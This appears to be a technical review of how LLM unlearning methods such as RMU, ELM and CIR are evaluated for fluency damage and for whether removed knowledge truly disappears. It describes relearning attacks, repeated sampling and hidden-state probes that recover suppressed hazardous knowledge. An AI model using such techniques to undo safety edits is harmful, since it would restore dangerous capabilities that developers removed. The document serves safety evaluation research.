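Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the text has n tokens, and the model gives token t a probability of p(t) after reading the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · sum over tokens of log p(t) )

Suppose the answer is "Yeast makes gas bubbles" and the model gives its four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

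An edited model shouldn't score its own text, because it may give a high probability to its own gibberish. Gandikota and colleagues instead ask the edited model questions from WMDP and let it write up to 500 tokens. They then compute the answer's perplexity under an unedited Llama-3.1-8B, and call this reverse perplexity.

Their description omits how tokens were sampled and how the answers' perplexities were combined into one number. Both choices affect the result. If nine answers have a perplexity of 5 and the tenth has 205, the average is 25 but the median is 5. RMU's perplexity of 24.8 could therefore mean that most answers are somewhat odd or that a few are terrible.

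An edited model's reverse perplexity can only be safely compared with that of its original version, because unedited models also differ. Their scores are 3.6 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6.0 for Zephyr-7B and 10.5 for Mistral-7B, so no single threshold marks a good score. ELM's 10.9 on Zephyr is a clear rise for that model but would be normal for Mistral. Llama-3.1-8B may also assign lower perplexity to text from other Llama models, since they are closely related.

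### Why endless repetition gets a good score

Suppose a model answers every question by writing "dough" 500 times. The scoring model might give the first "dough" a probability of 1/1,000, the second 1/20 and, with the pattern now established, each of the rest 98%. The perplexity of the whole answer is about 1.04, far lower than any sensible answer could achieve. Word salad in which every token has a probability of 1/500 would have a perplexity of 500.

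Several of Gandikota and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice, although they don't discuss it. The table compares some of their edited models with a suitable reference. In the second row, ELM was trained with random targets in its erase loss and Wikipedia text in its fluency loss.

| Model | Version | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | full ELM | 56.6 | 11.0 |
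| Zephyr-7B | ELM with both targets replaced | 58.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM without the retain loss | 24 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 40.1 | 4.1 |

The version with both targets replaced scored better than full ELM, even though it answered a virology question by repeating the meaningless word "crefactor" with a rising count. This is only one printed answer and may not be typical. The version of ELM without a fluency loss answered the same question with blank lines, which should also be easy to predict, yet its average was 29.8.

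The results for Llama-3-8B are harder to dismiss. Without the retain loss, the model's MMLU score fell to chance, but its reverse perplexity barely changed from the original model's. After RMU, MMLU fell by 22 points and MT-Bench fell from 5.6 to 3.9, while reverse perplexity improved, falling to less than half its original value. Repetition may explain these reverse perplexity scores, but the models might instead have written short, simple sentences. Gandikota and colleagues print no text from either model, so readers can't check. In either case, a large change in reverse perplexity, whether up or down, is a reason to read the model's answers.

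Stronger evidence comes from speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) compares readable excerpts from two such models with excerpts of gibberish. In its examples, the readable speech had higher perplexity than the gibberish under all three language models used for scoring, because the gibberish often consisted of short, repeated fragments. Predictive entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, separated the two. The speech models had not undergone unlearning, so a developer would need to check that entropy also works for an edited model.

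### When the text breaks and when removal fails

Gandikota and colleagues tested RMU, Representation Noising and ELM on four models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The WMDP column lists the biology score first and the cybersecurity score second.

| Model | Version | Reverse perplexity | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | WMDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 6.0 | 7.3 | 58.5 | 64.4 / 44.3 |
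| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 24.8 | 7.2 | 57.5 | 30.5 / 27.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | Representation Noising | 25.0 | 6.6 | 53.3 | 29.7 / 37.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 10.9 | 7.1 | 56.6 | 29.7 / 27.2 |
| Mistral-7B | original | 10.5 | 3.2 | 59.7 | 67.6 / 44.3 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 29.9 | 1.0 | 27.1 | 33.5 / 28.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Representation Noising | 26.7 | 2.1 | 55.0 | 35.3 / 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B | ELM | 15.3 | 3.7 | 55.4 | 28.7 / 26.4 |
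| Llama-3-8B | original | 9.1 | 5.6 | 62.1 | 71.2 / 45.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 4.1 | 3.9 | 40.1 | 49.4 / 37.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Representation Noising | 4.9 | 5.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 / 43.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 4.5 | 4.8 | 57.2 | 33.3 / 26.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | original | 3.6 | 7.8 | 63.7 | 71.3 / 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 3.0 | 7.4 | 56.5 | 46.2 / 31.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Representation Noising | 3.5 | 6.7 | 60.1 | 59.9 / 44.1 |
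| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 7.4 | 7.7 | 61.6 | 32.2 / 27.2 |

They also removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-Chat. This test included WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method by Eldan and Russinovich that trains the model on altered versions of the books' text.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Questions about the books (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
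| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| WhoIsHarryPotter | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

Apart from ELM, the methods that removed much of the knowledge also produced improbable text. The four runs that lowered the biology score to about 35% or less all had a reverse perplexity of at least 24.8. In the other six runs, the text was predictable, with a reverse perplexity of at most 4.9, but the model still answered at least 46% of questions about the targeted subject correctly.

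The pattern may also depend on the model. The four runs with improbable text all used Zephyr-7B or Mistral-7B, and Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. The other six used Llama models, and another Llama model scored their text.

ELM is the exception because it removed the most knowledge in nearly every comparison and its reverse perplexity never exceeded 15.3. However, the claim that its text is more fluent than both rivals' holds only for Zephyr and Mistral. On Llama-3-8B, RMU had a slightly lower reverse perplexity than ELM. On the Instruct version, ELM doubled the original model's reverse perplexity, while both rivals slightly lowered it. Those rivals removed much less knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show which method would produce better text if all three removed the same amount.

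### How strong are the baselines?

Gandikota and colleagues measured a reverse perplexity of 24.8 for Zephyr-7B edited with RMU. They downloaded the edited model that Li and colleagues had released, so poor tuning by a rival team can't explain the score.

They trained the other RMU models themselves. For Mistral-7B, they chose the run with the lowest WMDP scores among those that didn't completely lose their MMLU performance, yet its MMLU score was only two points above guessing. The high learning rate may be the cause. Dang and colleagues got a better result at a lower rate, but they used Adaptive RMU, so their result doesn't test this directly.

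Atil and colleagues provide a better check. They fine-tuned at 0.00005, the same rate as Dang and colleagues, and gave Mistral-7B a combined score of 0.40 after ordinary RMU. That score is forgetting, which can't exceed 1, multiplied by

(MMLU − 0.25) / 0.75

The second factor must therefore be at least 0.40, which means an MMLU score of at least 55%. Mistral also kept most of its MMLU score after RMU in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, so ordinary RMU doesn't necessarily ruin this model.

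However, a low learning rate doesn't guarantee success. In the same experiments by Atil and colleagues, Adaptive RMU scored 0.00 on Mistral, which means the model's MMLU score had fallen to about chance.

The RMU baseline on Llama-3-8B also looks weak. In the work on random perturbations, RMU removed more knowledge from that model than it did in Gandikota and colleagues' tests, yet left MMLU at 60.3% rather than 40.1%. None of these other studies evaluated the text its edited model wrote about the removed subject, so the fluency of a well-tuned RMU model is known for Zephyr but not for Mistral or Llama-3.

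### Counting repeated phrases

A simple way to detect repetition is to divide the number of different words, or of different pairs of neighbouring words, by the total number of words or pairs. Researchers call a run of n words an n-gram, so these ratios are the shares of distinct 1-grams and 2-grams. The next table gives both ratios, calculated without punctuation, for ELM's repeated word with the rising count and for three of the invented baking answers.

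| Output | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "The dough dough dough dough dough dough" | 2 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| "crefactor" with a rising count | 9 of 18 | 17 of 17 |
| "Oven whereas of seventeen kneadly, the lamp upward were" | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| "Dough rises because the salt in it swells as it warms." | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 |

Word salad gets a perfect score on both measures, and scores higher than the grammatical sentence on distinct words. The rising count also gets a perfect score for word pairs, because each new number makes a new pair, but counting single words reveals the problem. Counting longer phrases is better for detecting whole sentences that repeat, such as "The following is a list of deprecated messages," which a model edited with Representation Noising kept writing under an automated attack.

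*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), a paper on editing individual facts, measures repetition by counting repeated phrases of one to four words. An answer that kept repeating "Dutch language" got a count of 183. A raw count tends to grow with the length of the answer, so the share of phrases that are distinct is a better measure for comparing answers of different lengths. That share still falls as ordinary text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is best to compare passages of equal length.

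Two recent evaluations of unlearning measure repetition on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses an entropy score on 1,000 of those instructions, and *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the frequencies of two- and three-word phrases. Both also report a win rate, which is how often another language model, acting as judge, prefers the edited model's answer to the original's. A rate far below 50% means the edit has made the answers worse. In *Learning What to Forget*, the judge isn't told which model wrote which answer.

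These measures can detect damage to answers on unrelated prompts, but they would not detect a model that breaks only when someone mentions baking. Small samples also make the win rate imprecise. *Unlearning That Lasts* used 300 prompts for its main results and 100 for others because of the cost of judging. If there are no ties, chance can move the rate by about 10 points in either direction with 100 prompts and by about 6 with 300.

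### Ratings by another language model

A model that writes gibberish can score well on metrics that compare its answers with the forgotten text. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained with gradient ascent wrote "always always always" in response to questions about the forget set, the retain set, real authors and general facts. Its forgetting score looked good because it no longer answered any of the questions.

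The same can happen with RMU. Cong and colleagues used it on MUSE, a test of removing books or news articles. On the books, RMU lowered the score for knowledge of the removed text from 47.1 to 0.6, and the score on retained material from 69.1 to 0.8. A model retrained without the removed books scored 30.3 on the removed text and 68.7 on the retained material. On the news articles, RMU kept 49.6 of the original 55.5 points on retained material. The collapse on the books is obvious from the retained score, but someone who looked only at the forgetting score might think RMU had worked very well.

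Cong and colleagues measured forgetting and fluency separately. They asked edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 200 questions about TOFU's forgotten authors, using greedy decoding and a limit of 128 tokens per answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how natural the language was, from 0 to 5, and how far each answer's meaning was from the forgotten answer. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. EASE, Cong and colleagues' own method, corrects the logits while the model runs.

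| Version | Usefulness (0 to 1) | Naturalness (0 to 5) | Distance from forgotten answer (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.73 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| retrained without the forget set | 0.75 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| gradient difference | 0.55 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| NPO | 0.70 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.72 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| EASE | 0.72 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Gradient difference comes close to the retrained model on distance, but its text is barely language. RMU's text is somewhat less natural than the original model's, and its printed answers include small stutters such as "leadership-leadership" and "writes – writes books". A reader would notice these at once, but they would hardly change a repetition score.

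The naturalness prompt omits the question, so a judge could give the invented reply about the ferry full marks even if the question was about bread. The distance rating wouldn't reveal the problem either, because an irrelevant answer is also far from the forgotten one. A judge needs to see the question and rate relevance separately.

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate fluency from 0 to 2. Their method identifies sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on text about the removed subject than on harmless text, then trains adapters to suppress them. Each cell in the table gives the fluency rating, followed by accuracy on questions about the removed subject.

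| Model and subject | Original | RMU | ELM | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 1.24 / 68.3% | 0.56 / 34.5% | 0.25 / 41.4% | 0.77 / 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 1.07 / 55.3% | 0.76 / 27.8% | 0.14 / 27.8% | 0.92 / 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 1.27 / 41.0% | 0.68 / 33.7% | 0.99 / 30.8% | 1.14 / 29.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 1.05 / 33.9% | 0.64 / 28.7% | 0.76 / 28.9% | 0.81 / 27.3% |

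On cybersecurity, ELM did better than RMU. On biology, ELM's text was worse than RMU's on both models, which contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' result on Zephyr-7B. One possible reason is that ELM deliberately changes the subject, which Ashuach and colleagues criticise as abrupt. This may have lowered the judge's rating, but reverse perplexity doesn't penalise it if the text is fluent.

Poor tuning is another possibility. ELM lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 46.3% to 35.8% in the biology experiment, which suggests the edit was too strong. ELM did badly here when the developers of a rival method trained it, as RMU did on Mistral when ELM's developers trained it.

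The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, may also have rated CRISP too highly. It had written the 20 sentences per subject that CRISP uses to keep its text coherent, and a model may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own. It also helped write the test prompts. The 100 prompts for each subject mix general topics, such as genetics, with topics closer to the removed knowledge, such as infection, so an average over all of them can't show whether the damage is confined to the removed subject.

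### A test protocol

A useful test has to cover all three places where damage can appear. About 200 prompts for each is a reasonable start. Even if none of the 200 answers is broken, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

| Prompts | Example | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| the removed subject | "What makes bread dough rise?" | readable and relevant; a refusal or a wrong fact is acceptable |
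| harmless prompts that touch it | "A baker sells twelve loaves at three pounds each. How much does she take?" | readable and correct |
| unrelated prompts | "What is the capital of Peru?" | readable and correct |

The harmless prompts work best in pairs. For example, the question about the baker could be paired with one about a bookseller who sells twelve books at the same price. If the edited model fails only on the baker question, the baking words are probably the cause.

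Ling and colleagues use a similar design, placing either a harmless cue or one close to the removed subject before the same MMLU question. With the second kind of cue, the RMU model answered 50.0% correctly, down from 56.4% on ordinary MMLU. RMU-LAT, a variant that adds adversarial training on hidden states, fell from 57.5% to 42.2%. Ling and colleagues also measure how far each cue shifts the logits of the four answer letters from the original model's, which can show a disturbance too small to change the chosen letter. Having the models write out answers to the same prompts would show whether their text breaks too.

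The original and edited models should answer every prompt under the same conditions:

```
for each prompt, with the original model and the edited model:
    write 1 answer with greedy decoding
    write 5 answers with random sampling
    allow up to 500 tokens, and keep empty answers

for each answer:
    note whether it is empty or reaches the 500-token limit
    divide it into passages of 50 tokens
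    in each passage, measure:
        the share of distinct words and distinct word pairs
        perplexity under a third, unedited model
    have a judge that sees the prompt rate fluency and relevance
```

Greedy decoding is more likely to reveal repetition, and sampling is more likely to reveal word salad, even when the underlying probabilities are distorted in the same way. Sampling should use the settings that users will have. It may also reveal a fact that the model was supposed to forget and that the greedy answer leaves out. This is a failure to remove the fact, so it should be counted separately from degeneration.

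Scoring short passages separately matters because an answer can begin well and then collapse, as it often does after Representation Rerouting. The work on speech models found that gibberish can be brief, and that a rule requiring it in three consecutive stretches would have missed most cases in some models. The perplexity of each passage should be calculated given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. If possible, the scoring model should come from a different family than the edited one.

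A developer can set limits for each measure that flag about 2% of the original model's answers. Greedy and sampled text need separate limits, because even an undamaged model tends to repeat itself more under greedy decoding. Perplexity needs both an upper limit, to catch word salad, and a lower one, to catch repetition. Someone should then read a few dozen flagged answers and as many unflagged ones to check that the limits match what a person would call broken.

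The result is a percentage of broken answers for each set of prompts and each way of decoding. Averaging these percentages would hide the difference between a model that fails only on baking and one that fails everywhere. When comparing two methods, a developer should first tune them to about the same WMDP score, because a weaker edit will usually leave the text more fluent.

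## Checking whether knowledge is gone or only unusable

Suppose an edited model handles every harmless prompt well but scores 25% on multiple-choice questions about baking, the score expected from guessing. The model may no longer hold the fact that yeast makes dough rise, or it may still hold the fact but be unable to express anything sensible about baking. Neither the score nor gibberish in its answers shows which is true.

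To help tell whether knowledge is gone or only unusable, researchers can use a probe to try to read the answer from the hidden states, ask the model the same question many times with tokens picked at random, or train the model further and measure how much of the knowledge comes back. Ideally, they would compare the results with those from a model that never saw the subject, because that model can also guess correctly by luck and learn from further training.

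| Test | If the fact is gone | If the model can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| probe of hidden states | every probe does no better than guessing | a suitable probe may find the fact, unless the edit stops the model from recalling it |
| repeated sampling | the right answer appears only as often as lucky guesses | the right answer appears more often, unless the model writes only gibberish |
| further training on other facts from the subject | the score stays near guessing | the score rises well above guessing |

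### Probes and further training disagree

RMU's developers trained a linear probe at every layer on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested the probes on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the developers concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the information. ELM's developers found low probe scores for RMU and ELM, but probes could still recover some knowledge after Representation Noising, especially in cybersecurity.

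Further training, however, suggested that some of the knowledge remained. When RMU's developers trained an edited Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget text, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. That result comes from the first release of the method, which was apparently still CUT, but they draw the same conclusion about RMU. In the same kind of test on ELM, the biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering 36% of the drop from its original 64.4%. The cybersecurity score rose from 27.2% to 29.4%, recovering 13% of the drop from its original 44.3%.

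ELM looks more durable, but the two experiments used different models and perhaps different amounts of training. Forget text also states the facts, so a model trained on it could learn them from scratch. Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test, which trains the edited model on some of the facts and then checks it on others that it can't infer from them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that they recovered about 88% of the models' original accuracy this way.

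### How a probe can miss a fact

A probe reads hidden states, but the model stores facts in its weights. If an edit distorts the hidden state for "dough" at layer 7, later layers may never retrieve "yeast", so no hidden state will contain it. The weights that link the two words could still be intact. This would explain why cancelling RMU's added component restored much of the lost score.

The probe may also have too little training data. Half of WMDP's biology questions gives it about 640 examples, while a hidden state in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 entries. A linear probe with that many inputs can fit its training questions perfectly and still fail on new ones. Its failure on the edited model is evidence that the knowledge is gone only if the same probe succeeds on the original model.

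The probe's answer format also matters. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that an edit can defeat a multiple-choice probe by disturbing the ranking of a few candidate tokens. They instead trained a decoder at each layer to write free-text answers, using part of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, they recovered substantial information from edited models that seemed to have forgotten it. In one example, a model trained with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party mentioned in the news, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Such a decoder also learns what typical answers look like, so its score should be compared with that of a decoder trained on a model that never saw the forget set.

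They also give a theorem on why hidden states can contain information that the output lacks. Let v be a direction in the last hidden state and W the unembedding matrix. If every entry of W·v is the same, moving the hidden state along v adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The hidden state could therefore be shifted one way along v when the answer is "yeast" and the other way when it is "heat", without affecting the text.

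This algebra is sound, but the full theorem assumes the hidden state contains random noise independent of the context. An ordinary transformer computes the hidden state from the context with no randomness, so the assumption can't hold exactly. The theorem also doesn't show that RMU hides facts this way.

The proposed remedy, PARS, trains the model so that decoders fail at several layers at once. After further training on a small part of MUSE's news forget set, the PARS model reproduced 61% less of the text word for word than a model trained with SAM, an earlier method for resisting such training. Its score for knowledge of the articles was only 19% lower.

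*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns that unlearning may change the geometry of the residual stream without removing an association, so a probe that works on ordinary models may be unreliable on an edited one. However, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that models with more knowledge left in their hidden states were also more vulnerable to attacks. Probes are therefore useful for warning that knowledge may remain, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it was removed.

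### Asking the same question many times

If "heat" has a probability of 60% and "yeast" 30%, greedy decoding always picks "heat", but random sampling picks "yeast" 30% of the time.

In *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), the same group measured this risk. For each question, leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If each answer reveals the fact independently with probability p, then

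leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128. To estimate leak@k, the researchers sampled n = 200 answers per question and averaged over every possible choice of k of them. If c of the answers reveal the fact, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two revealing answers among 200, leak@64 is 54%.

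The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with answers sampled from its full output distribution. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, the group's own method, repeatedly samples answers during training and adds the revealing ones to the forget set.

| Version | Leak@1 (%) | Leak@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
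| original | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| gradient difference | 26.1 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The retrained model's training data never included the facts, yet 62.2% of them counted as leaked in 128 attempts. Many of TOFU's answers are evidently guessable, and the judge may make mistakes. NPO scored 12 points higher than the retrained model, which suggests that it left some knowledge behind, but most of its 74.5% could have occurred without any remaining knowledge. RULE scored far below the retrained model, so it suppresses even lucky guesses, as LUNAR does.

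On WMDP biology, RMU's leakage rose with the number of samples when sampling was highly random. For multiple-choice answers this proves little, since a model that picks letters at random has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts. The free-text results are better evidence. A judge comparing RMU's written answers with the correct ones found almost no leakage when sampling was nearly greedy, but found that leakage clearly rose with the number of samples when sampling was highly random.

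NPO, by contrast, scored zero for leakage in free text because its output was gibberish, so repeated sampling needs a separate check that the answers are readable.

### Neurons that hide a fact

An edit can also leave a fact's supporting neurons alone and strengthen others that oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this by estimating each neuron's influence on the correct answer:

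influence = activation × rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and small increases in it raise the probability of "yeast" at a rate of 0.1 per unit, the neuron's influence is 2 × 0.1 = +0.2. Erasing the fact should shrink such positive influences, while hiding it would create large negative ones.

For most of the methods they tested, negative influence grew much more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible for that growth "spurious unlearning neurons". The measure describes only small changes around the current activations, so it doesn't prove that a particular neuron stores the fact. But it suggests why later training can bring the fact back, since that training only has to weaken the opposing neurons.

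Their remedy, SSIUU, penalizes changes in negative influence during unlearning. They tested it on two models, each with three billion parameters, that had to forget facts about celebrities. The table gives accuracy on forgotten facts after further training; before that training, accuracy was 0%. The related training used a tenth of the forget set, and the test covered other forgotten facts. The unrelated training used general instructions.

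| Model | Method | After related training (%) | After unrelated training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | RMU | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 | NPO | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | SSIUU | 4.8 | 13.0 |

RMU's recovery after related training is large, but the smaller figures are less convincing. Unlearning stopped when accuracy reached 33%, apparently the level of guessing, so any disturbance that shuffles the answers could raise a score from zero to 15% or 20%. Some of the samples also seem very small. For instance, the unrounded SSIUU result on Qwen is 4.76%, which matches one in 21.

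### Which changes last

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains recovery through the directions in which activations vary. Across forget texts, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation and tend to represent features common to many texts. Many minor directions account for the rest and contain more of what is specific to each text. Unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions. The paper found that further training often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in minor directions.

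A simplified, linear analysis gives the share of the change that training reverses in a direction with variance σ²:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−b·σ²·T)

T is the number of training steps and b is a constant. If b·T is 0.03, a direction with variance 100 recovers 95% of its change, while one with variance 1 recovers only 3%. The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the hidden states before computing the forget loss, so that training concentrates on the others.

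Sondej and Yang (2025) had earlier proposed a similar idea in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. When they trained a small model to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, its recall of Madrid as the capital of Spain weakened 84% as much. The model uses the same general features to recall both facts, such as those for capitals and for the grammar before the answer. Text on related facts also activates those features, so further training on it can repair them and bring back the forgotten fact.

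CIR therefore excludes common features from the weight update. In a linear layer, an update computed from one input affects another input in proportion to their dot product. Suppose "dough" has the input (2, −1, 0, 1), "Peru" has (2, 0, 1, 0), and the first entry is a feature common to all text. The dot product of "dough" with itself is 6 and with "Peru" is 4, so an update on "dough" affects "Peru" 67% as strongly as it affects "dough". Setting the first entry of "dough" to zero before computing the update removes the effect on "Peru".

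The real method uses principal component analysis to find common directions, then removes the average and the top components from both the MLP inputs and the gradients at the MLP outputs. Sondej and Yang combine it with a forget loss called MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP's output towards a right angle with its original value. They penalise the dot product instead of the cosine because a model can lower the cosine just by adding a long vector to the output.

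On WMDP biology, CIR reportedly produced a lasting reduction in accuracy more than 30 times that of Representation Rerouting, with a thirtieth of the general damage. But the difference in damage largely reflects the stopping rules, which allowed Representation Rerouting a 3% rise in loss on Wikipedia text and CIR only 0.1%. Under the stricter limit, no other method lowered accuracy by more than one point. CIR also had an easier task than RMU originally did, because CIR's forget set consisted of simple sentences written from the test questions.

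### Does a cleaner edit last longer?

Sondej and Yang make the stronger claim that even 0.1% general degradation makes unlearning vulnerable to reversal. They base this on 50 unlearning runs with variants of CIR on Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, they recorded the cybersecurity score when the loss on retain text first rose 0.1% above its starting value, then continued unlearning. Retraining the model afterwards brought the score back up, but never above that level. It usually reversed the forgetting that happened after the threshold, but not the forgetting from before it.

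If this holds generally, an edit that leaves ordinary text undamaged should also be more durable. However, the threshold was chosen by trial and error as the highest one that fitted the pattern. Damage also grows as training proceeds, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of longer training in these runs.

The MCU experiments are a separate test. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Damage is the percentage rise in loss on Wikipedia text. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 68.4% on questions about the years of historical events. Further training used facts that were not in the test.

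| Subject | Method | Damage (%) | Score after unlearning (%) | Score after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cybersecurity | RMU | 20.7 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| cybersecurity | RMU + CIR | 0.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| cybersecurity | RMU + CIR + MCU | 0.6 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| cybersecurity | MLP breaking | 13.2 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| cybersecurity | MLP breaking + CIR | 0.1 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| cybersecurity | MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 0.1 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
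| historical years | RMU + CIR | 10.2 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| historical years | MLP breaking + CIR | 1.0 | 32.7 | 39.4 |

Adding CIR reduced both damage and recovery, as Sondej and Yang would predict. But damage is a poor predictor of how much knowledge returns. RMU with CIR caused only 0.6% damage on cybersecurity and still regained most of its lost score. On historical years it caused 10.2% damage, but its score rose by only 6.7 points. MLP breaking had the same rise with a tenth of the damage.

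Staying within 0.1% does not guarantee durability either. MLP breaking with CIR did so, but its score still rose from 20.2% to 37.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so about 12 points of that rise are above chance. Sondej and Yang also saw noticeable recovery on cybersecurity. They suspect some questions are guessable, because the correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where further training raised accuracy.

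The choice of directions mattered even at equal damage. Removing 32 dominant directions from the forget loss gave a final score of 31.6%, compared with 37.6% for 32 random ones. The benefit is less certain in biology, where the final score was 36.7% with two directions removed and 24.3% with four, perhaps because single runs vary a lot. Without CIR, MCU did little for RMU on cybersecurity, lowering the final score only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

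*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) treats damage and reversibility as separate properties, which fits these results better than a single threshold does. It describes four combinations of the two, including a case where forgetting seemed irreversible but general ability remained intact.

None of this shows that readable answers about the removed subject make forgetting last. A model's loss on Wikipedia text can stay normal while it writes gibberish about baking, or while a forget word in a harmless question spoils its answer. To test whether readability matters, someone would have to train several models to the same forgetting score, measure how readable their answers on the subject are, and compare how much knowledge each recovers after the same further training.

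### Is "unlearning" the right word?

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset. They classify RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, NPO as suppression of outputs and LUNAR as a form of refusal. They object to calling all of these unlearning because the name implies a guarantee that most experiments never test. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and later has to remove their influence. A model that refuses those problems would pass many tests of forgetting, but it could still be better at mathematics because of the solutions.

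One could reply that the model often only has to stop revealing the information. RMU's developers had in mind a provider that keeps the weights private, applies the edit as the last step before offering the model to the public, and lets users see only its outputs. These users can't retrain the model to recover the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs, but they want developers to call it suppression and judge it as such.

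The reply is convincing for hazardous knowledge behind a provider's interface if the suppression survives repeated sampling, since users can ask the same question hundreds of times. The reply is much weaker for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can train it further. Suppression doesn't meet the stated aim of a legal duty to delete data, even if no user ever extracts the data.

Yoon and colleagues would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if developers added a qualifier that stated the guarantee. For example, developers could call RMU "capability unlearning", as long as nobody took a low WMDP score as proof that RMU had deleted the knowledge.
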